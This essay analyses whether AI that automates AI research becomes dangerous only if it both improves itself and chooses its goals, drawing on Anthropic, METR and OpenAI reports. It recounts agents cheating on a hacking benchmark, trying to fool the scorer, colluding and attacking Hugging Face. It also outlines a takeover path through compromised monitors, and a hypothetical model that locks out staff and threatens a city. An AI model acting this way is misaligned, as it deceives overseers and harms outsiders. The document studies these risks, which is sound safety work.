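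Anthropic's oversight figures suggest that people can directly inspect very little of this work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. These systems look for dangerous actions rather than bad science, but judging research results at that scale would present the same difficulty, and a company that wants people to make those judgements would need enough people to do it.

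### Research judgement as a capability

If choosing a good experiment is a skill, AI systems may get better at it, as they have at coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an earlier essay with data up to May 2026, gives evidence on three parts of research.

To measure how well models carry out work, Anthropic uses a test that closely resembles the coding model's original assignment. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't predict the speed-up on a real training run, but the comparison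 between models is fair.

A second project gave agents more choice. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80, a method that reached 70 would have closed half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and roughly $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, shared findings with each other and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

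This is good evidence that agents can choose useful experiments when they get a score for their results. The score makes this judgment much easier, because an agent that picks a poor experiment soon finds out and can try another. The evidence is weaker that agents can choose well when a poor choice wastes a month.

The third test measured choice more directly. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

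The comparison favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the person went wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had made a strong move, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If models win roughly 64% of comparisons at detours and 20% at strong moves, they would win half of all comparisons only if about two thirds came from detours. Most researchers presumably go wrong less often than that. The judge also had information about where the person's step had led but could only estimate where the model's would have led. Both the contestant and the judge were versions of Claude.

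So the test suggests that newer models are better than older ones at avoiding a particular kind of mistake, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals in engineering and research, but that "research taste" may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire.

Better execution can also change which tasks people choose. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says it wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes now took little enough effort to be worth making, even if the engineers cared no more about these errors than before.

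### Results that the experts rejected

An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents open research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results.

The more interesting possible explanations for the agents' failure are that they chose experiments that couldn't answer the question, or that they ran reasonable experiments but drew the wrong conclusions or stopped too early. Poor priorities can't be to blame, because people chose the questions. A simple failure of execution is also unlikely, because the agents managed the engineering, although a program can run from start to finish and still contain an error that spoils the result.

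The rejections alone don't settle this, but further trials could. Researchers could give the agents the original authors' list of experiments and let them do the rest. If the authors then accepted the result, the agents' earlier mistake was in choosing experiments. Researchers could also ask an agent to find weaknesses in the finished work. If it raised the same objections as the authors, it had the necessary judgement and the first agents hadn't used it. If it approved the work, poor judgement would be the more likely problem.

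My guess is judgement, mainly because of the contrast with the weak-supervisor project. There, the agents had a rubric for which results were good, and they did better than people. On an open question, the agents have to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like. But the test consisted of two case studies, and researchers may be hard to please when someone answers their question differently than they would have.

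### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a person spends 10 hours of a 100-hour research project choosing what to do and 90 hours doing it. If an AI does the 90 hours of work s times as fast and the person still chooses what to do, the project takes 10 + 90/s hours.

| Speed of carrying out | Hours for the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 1 |
| 3 times | 40 | 2.5 |
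| 10 times | 19 | 5.3 |
| 52 times | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| Instant | 10 | 10 |

If people still do work that took a share c of the original time, and the rest becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(c + (1 − c)/s), which cannot exceed 1/c. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If people still do the choosing, and it takes a tenth of the time, the project can become at most ten times faster, however fast execution gets. If people also did the judging, and it took another tenth, the limit would be five times.

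Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic says the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The calculation leaves out a good deal, and some of these omissions make the limit too high. Carrying out an experiment includes waiting for the computer, and a training run doesn't finish sooner because an AI wrote the code quickly. If 40 of the 90 hours are waiting time that nobody can shorten, the limit falls from ten to two.

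Choosing may also take longer as everything else gets faster. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that when ideas take almost no effort to generate, the bottleneck becomes allocating the scarce resources needed to test them. The paper is mostly about laboratories and clinical trials, where testing is slow and expensive, and it predicts faster progress in fields where a computer can check the results. AI research is largely such a field, but computing power is still scarce. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

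Other omissions make the limit too low. The AI could help the person choose, and if it cut their 10 hours to 5, the limit would double to 20. A researcher who has the resources to run all ten candidate experiments also doesn't need to work out which is the most promising. Finally, the formula measures hours rather than discoveries. An AI that raised the success rate of projects from one in ten to two in ten would double the number of discoveries without saving any hours.

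The formula also treats the division of labour as fixed. If faster research produces a successor that is good at choosing tasks, people may hand over that work too, and their speed would no longer limit the pace of research. The slower people are compared with the rest of the process, the more a company loses by keeping them in that role.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Newer evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main estimate, that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute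 is not the reason. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, though it sees some signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

If that is right, AI can speed up AI research considerably while people still choose most of the tasks. METR (2026) made a related point in May, when it criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

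The bottleneck calculation also applies to another of METR's findings. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate and an overall doubling could both be true if the part of the work that went 12 times faster had previously taken about 55 of every 100 hours and the rest didn't change. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

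METR's overall estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't verify much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap.

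METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it has changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such an extrapolation assumes that AI will take over choosing and judging about as smoothly as it took over coding. One reason for caution is METR's conclusion, as summarized by McCandlish, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

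In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Choosing the experiment and choosing the end

Suppose the coding model has enough computing power for one experiment. Harder practice problems have a 30% chance of raising the successor's mathematics score by 4 points, an expected gain of 1.2 points. A new reward formula has an 80% chance of raising it by 1 point, an expected gain of 0.8 points. If the company wants the highest expected score, the model should choose the practice problems. To make this choice, the model needs good estimates of the chances and the gains. Improving those estimates makes it more capable without changing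 the goal the company set.

A third experiment might have a 90% chance of raising the successor's score for admitting uncertainty by 1 point. The probabilities don't determine whether that expected gain of 0.9 points is worth more than an expected gain of 1.2 points in mathematics, so somebody has to decide how much each kind of improvement is worth. If the company asked only for a "better" successor, the model has to decide, and it then chooses part of the goal even if it never meant to depart from its instructions. Choosing a task can mean anything from choosing a step to choosing a final goal, and a vague research assignment can move a model part of the way toward choosing the final goal.

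The agents in the weak-supervisor project had no such gap to fill, because the rubric defined success. Anthropic gives "What should the team build next quarter?" as an example of the most senior work, and that question leaves a large gap. A model could get better at answering it by predicting more accurately which projects will succeed, or by judging their value more as its managers would. Only the predictions are easy to check against what happens.

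Even a model that only chooses experiments can affect what its successor pursues. The practice problems might raise the successor's mathematics score but also teach it to answer confidently when it is guessing. If nobody measured that, the coding model would have done exactly what the company asked, and the next model to choose experiments would be overconfident about its own results.

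## Whether danger requires both

An overconfident successor would be a nuisance for the company, not a catastrophe. It is tempting to think that catastrophe becomes possible only when a system improves itself and also decides for itself what to pursue. Stated exactly, the claim is:

> An AI system can cause a catastrophe through its own pursuit of goals only if it both improves itself and selects its own goals.

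"Catastrophe" here means something like people permanently losing control of their future. The claim doesn't cover accidents or people who use AI to do harm. It is that a system needs both abilities to be dangerous, not that having both is enough to make it dangerous. One convincing case of a dangerous system that lacked either ability would refute it.

If danger required both goal selection and self-improvement, developers would need to prevent only one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 8%. If every route to it requires both abilities, preventing self-improvement removes the whole risk. But if 3 of the 8 percentage points come from routes that require only goal selection, and 1 comes from routes that require neither, preventing self-improvement still leaves a 4% chance.

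The table gives one case for each combination.

| | Doesn't select its own goals | Selects its own goals, in some sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't improve itself** | A translation program | Agents that abandon their assignment to attack another company |
| **Improves itself** | A network of AI services that automates AI research | Agents that secretly steer the training of their successors |

According to the claim, only the bottom-right cell could contain a catastrophe. The translation program looks harmless, and *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses translation as its example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. The program could still do harm by mistranslating a safety manual, but that would be an accident.

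### Improvement without an agent

Most stories about recursive self-improvement involve one agent that rewrites itself. Drexler thinks automating AI research makes such an agent unnecessary. As AI systems take over more research tasks, AI technology improves faster, which makes the remaining tasks easier to automate. This is recursive improvement of the kind Sienicki and Sienicki describe, spread across many programs and people.

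In the coding model's company, one program might suggest changes to the training code while others write the changes, run the tests and look for jobs that customers need done. Each program does its job and stops. People decide which services to build, with help from models that predict what people would approve of. After a year every program might be much better, although none would have rewritten itself or had any aim beyond its own job. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services, a system that can provide nearly any service, including developing new ones.

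He also argues that by the time anyone could easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, the world would already have services at the same level, so there would be little reason to build one. His reason is that the techniques that let an agent improve itself would also speed up ordinary AI research, and developers would use them for that first. This differs from the usual story, in which an agent first becomes good at improving itself and then acquires dangerous skills.

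This is a good case that recursive improvement doesn't need a machine that picks its own goals. It is a weaker case for safety, and Drexler doesn't claim that his model is safe. He warns that such services could empower bad actors, supply addictive products and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. A government that controlled the network could use it to find better ways to break into other countries' power grids, and every service involved might do exactly what its users wanted.

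Misuse of this kind refutes the looser idea that AI is dangerous only if it both improves itself and chooses its own goals, but it is consistent with the claim as stated, because the goal comes from a person. It may also be the danger that grows most directly with the speed of improvement, since whoever directs the network benefits from each gain.

As in Drexler's model, people still set the research priorities at AI companies in 2026. But general-purpose agents do much of the work, whereas Drexler argued that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. He also argued that people could readily prevent advanced systems from colluding, though he thought the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a network of services needed more study. An incident at OpenAI has since shown how agents with separate, bounded tasks can start working together.

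### Agents that left their assignments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

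The incident began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so noticed one another's activity in a software store they all used. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But the agents believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they tried to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

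The agents chose tasks in several of the senses distinguished earlier.

| What agents did | Sense of choosing a task |
|---|---|
| Looked for ways to fool the scorer | Steps towards a passing score |
| Took up open jobs on the message board | A task from a menu, written by other agents |
| Carried out assignments from a coordinating agent | Adopting another agent's goal |
| Risked their own score to help the group | Unclear |

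One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* quotes an agent that noted how far it had moved from its original challenge. Shivam correctly says in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents pursued objectives beyond their original assignments, but such an objective can still be a means to a good score on the original assignment.

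Much of the evidence suggests that the coordinating agent did not want access to Hugging Face for its own sake. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. If it had wanted the access for its own sake, it would presumably have continued.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chance of a passing score, because the results would help others. An agent pursuing only its own score should have refused. But the recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little computing budget left, and they told at least one that it had no score to lose because it had already disqualified itself. Some of these sacrifices were therefore smaller than they appear. Wijk and colleagues also mention an OpenAI researcher's suggestion that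 training to collaborate in other settings had carried over. A trained habit of helping other agents could explain the behaviour without any new final goal, and it would be just as much of a problem.

These agents improved themselves a little, under the definition used here, which counts tools and procedures. They wrote and shared tools and invented procedures for dividing up the work, and the group reached results that single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have. But they didn't retrain themselves, most of their skill came from OpenAI's training, and the improvement was nothing like an intelligence explosion. They also decided to cheat before most of the tools existed, so self-improvement can't be why they left their assignments.

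The investigators acknowledge some serious limits. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. The general course of events seems well supported, but it is less certain why particular agents acted as they did.

The attack was also not a catastrophe, so it can't refute a claim about catastrophes. It does show that agents can take serious unauthorised action against outsiders without a cycle of self-improvement. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe would still require such a cycle has to explain why more capable agents of the same kind, which companies are already trying to build, couldn't do much worse.

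### Agents that steer their successors

One of the investigators described a way in which agents could go from incidents like this to a catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, imagines a group of agents that keeps a hidden operation running inside an AI company:

1. The agents compromise the systems that are meant to detect them.
2. The company goes on building more capable models, and the agents draw these into the group and try to make them loyal to it.
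3. The company hands more of its work to AI, until the group controls the development of future systems.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, which puts the group in a position to seize power.

Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation of this kind within six months, though she doesn't predict a takeover that soon. Half a year before the July attack, researchers had documented single agents cheating by editing tests or opening answer files. She judges the attack to be more than halfway from that cheating to a full takeover, but this is a personal impression, not a measurement. The agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and a group that planned for years would have to succeed at several things that nobody has seen agents do. It would also face Salib's problem of making more capable successors share its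 goals.

Although this path belongs in the "both" cell, the company makes most of the improvements. It trains the better models for its own reasons and would have done so without the hidden group of agents. The agents control what those models are for. So even here, the danger depends more on a machine gaining influence over a process people are already running than on a machine raising its own capability.

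### Other sources of capability and bad goals

The claim treats self-improvement as the source of dangerous capability, but people can build the capability too. If a company trains a model until it is better than any human hacker, the model can do the same damage whether people or an earlier model designed the training.

A system can come into conflict with people while pursuing a goal they gave it, if they specified it badly. The claim also leaves this out, because it treats a system's choice of its own goals as the source of conflict. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only the intended flaw, but they pursued a passing score without following that restriction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

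Suppose people train an extremely capable model and then freeze its weights so that it can't improve. They tell it to make sure nothing interrupts a training run for a year. The model works out that the staff are most likely to interrupt the run. It copies the run to computers they don't know about, locks them out of their own and threatens to cut the power to a nearby city if anyone interferes. It has neither improved itself nor chosen its final goal, so it belongs in the same cell as the translation program. If such a model is possible, an AI can be dangerous without doing both.

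Nobody told the model to lock out the staff, so a defender could reply that it did select goals. It did, but only in the sense that any planner selects steps. A defender could also count every new tool as self-improvement. These broad readings make the claim more plausible, but they reduce it to little more than the idea that a dangerous AI would have to make plans and use tools. The claim is important if it requires recursive self-improvement and a self-chosen final goal, but then it seems to be wrong.

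The claim gets weaker in two steps:

1. **As stated:** a catastrophe requires self-improvement and a self-chosen goal.
2. **If people can build the capability:** it requires high capability, however the system got it, and a self-chosen goal.
3. **If assigned goals can also do harm:** it requires high capability and the pursuit of some goal, whoever supplied it, in ways that people would want to stop.

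### Carlsmith's conditions

The last version is close to the starting point of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks what a system would need for its pursuit of power to be a serious threat, and names three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give people power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
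- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** The model it plans with is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people.

A strategically aware system could answer questions like "what would happen if I had more computing power?" about as well as a person, and would use the answers in its plans. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo is a planner in Carlsmith's sense, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the board.

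Carlsmith says he doesn't assume that the system can modify itself. He also doesn't assume that its planning is open-ended, so a system that plans only when someone gives it a task can qualify. Its objectives don't need to be simple or constant. The frozen model in charge of the training run meets all three of his conditions.

OpenAI's agents clearly met the planning condition. They also had some strategic awareness, since they understood how access to other people's computers could help them. It is less clear whether they outperformed the best human hackers, and a group of 700 is hard to compare with a person.

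Such systems would be worse than ordinary faulty machines because they seek power, and so may work against every attempt to correct them. Carlsmith contrasts them with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop anyone from cleaning it. A system that does harm without seeking power likewise won't resist when people step in, and it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows.

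Carlsmith's conditions are closer to necessary than sufficient. For a catastrophe, developers must also have strong reasons to build such systems, find it much harder to build safe ones than attractive but unsafe ones, and deploy some that seek power in unintended ways. People must then fail to contain the result. In April 2021 he put the chance of all this by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. His original estimate gave a 65% chance that such systems would become possible and affordable to build. If they did, the remaining conditions had only about an 8% chance of all being met (0.05/0.65), so most of his doubt was about those conditions.

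Self-improvement and the choice of a final goal still matter as possible causes of danger. Self-improvement is one way for a system to reach advanced capability, perhaps so quickly that people have little time to react. A change of final goal is one way for a system to end up with a harmful objective.

### Two notions of intelligence

Carlsmith's conditions leave room for a system that understands the world well enough to see the value of power but still pursues a harmful objective. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that anyone has given a sound argument for expecting such a system. They reconstruct the standard argument like this:

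1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning between premises.

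Müller and Cannon then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the premise about goals looks doubtful, because people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the premise about losing control looks doubtful. AlphaGo is superhuman at finding good moves, but it can't threaten anyone because it evaluates nothing outside the game.

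Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to think like the general. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. But if it can step outside the game to think about that, they find it arbitrary to assume that it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

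The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He points out that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in two ways. The machine might be able to consider the thought, or it might also come to accept it. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But if it cares only about winning, "bad" would mean "leads to fewer wins", and the answer could well be no. Its intelligence would then help it reject the thought that killing everyone is bad, just as it would help it reject the idea that the moon is made of green cheese.

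This reply works only if "bad" has no meaning that binds every intelligent agent, and Häggström admits that it might have one. Morality would stop the machine only if there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but gives it some probability, so it lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if the risk would otherwise be 10% and the tall order has a 30% chance of being true, the risk falls to 7%, provided that objective morality would protect people. Both sides accept that it might not. If it required maximising pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace people with something that experiences pleasure more efficiently.

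Häggström's argument seems stronger. A machine could be very good at stepping outside a game to find better ways of winning without ever being moved by the question of whether winning is worthwhile. But Müller and Cannon are right that the standard argument needs some reason to expect that a machine with general intelligence wouldn't revise its goal for the better, in addition to the possibility of a bad goal.

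The July attack provides a little evidence on this. OpenAI's agents stepped outside their assigned problem to think about the scorer, the other agents and a company that had nothing to do with the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, they also recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway. The ethical thought was accessible to them but didn't guide what they did. This is weak evidence about a superintelligent machine, because a language model can write that something is wrong without any moral insight, and a far more capable one might take the thought more seriously.

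Both sides think that an AI can be dangerous without choosing its own final goal. Müller and Cannon think that a highly capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly. Häggström's example of a dangerous AI, the paper-clip machine, keeps the goal that people gave it. If Müller and Cannon are right, the ability to reconsider a goal might even make a machine safer.

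### Limits on improvement and limits on authority

If danger doesn't require both abilities, no single kind of limit will cover every case.

Limits on improvement loops restrict how AI systems produce better AI systems. A company could require people to approve each new model before it helps to train the next one, cap the computing power for automated research, or keep some tests inaccessible to the research agents. Limits on scope and authority restrict what an agent can do in its current job, for example by limiting which computers it can access or requiring permission for certain actions.

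| Danger | Limits on improvement loops | Limits on scope and authority |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse fast AI research | Slow the growth of what they can misuse | Help little if the misuser is in charge |
| Agents leave their assignment | Do nothing about a model that already exists | Can prevent or contain the damage |
| Agents steer their successors | Let people reject a suspicious successor | Keep agents away from training code and monitors |
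| A very capable model pursues a badly specified goal | Help only if the capability came from such a loop | Help unless the model can get round them |

Misuse needs a further safeguard, which is control over who may use the systems and for what.

Limiting improvement loops mainly gives people more time to fix problems. Suppose they need three months to find and fix a dangerous tendency in a model. If capability, by some measure, doubles every year, the newest models will be about 19% more capable when the fix is ready. If it doubles every month, they will be eight times as capable, and the fix may no longer work. Drexler argues that oversight needn't slow research much, because people can guide and monitor it from outside the central loop. That seems plausible for research on what a program can do, where a mistake stays in the laboratory. It is less convincing if the agents doing the research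 can leave the laboratory on their own.

Limits on scope and authority would have made much more difference in July. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* lists OpenAI's plans, which include less internet access, better-isolated test environments, more monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and pauses when staff can't quickly resolve an alert. The monitoring looks promising, at least for now, because the agents worked hard to fake the record of their actions but wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing.

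These limits work only if the agents aren't clever enough to break them. OpenAI had already tried to keep its agents apart and offline. When it rebuilt the software store that they had misused, they found another way to misuse it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers could also give agents fewer reasons to cheat by checking that tasks are possible and by giving agents credit for reporting the ones that aren't, though this wouldn't change the agents' willingness to cheat.

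The two kinds of limit are hardest to separate when the agent's job is AI research. Such an agent needs computing power and access to training code, and a company that withholds them loses most of the benefit of automation. The company has less reason to let the agent control the tests for new models or the decision to use one. An agent with that authority could approve a successor that people would have rejected, even if the agent had never changed its own code.
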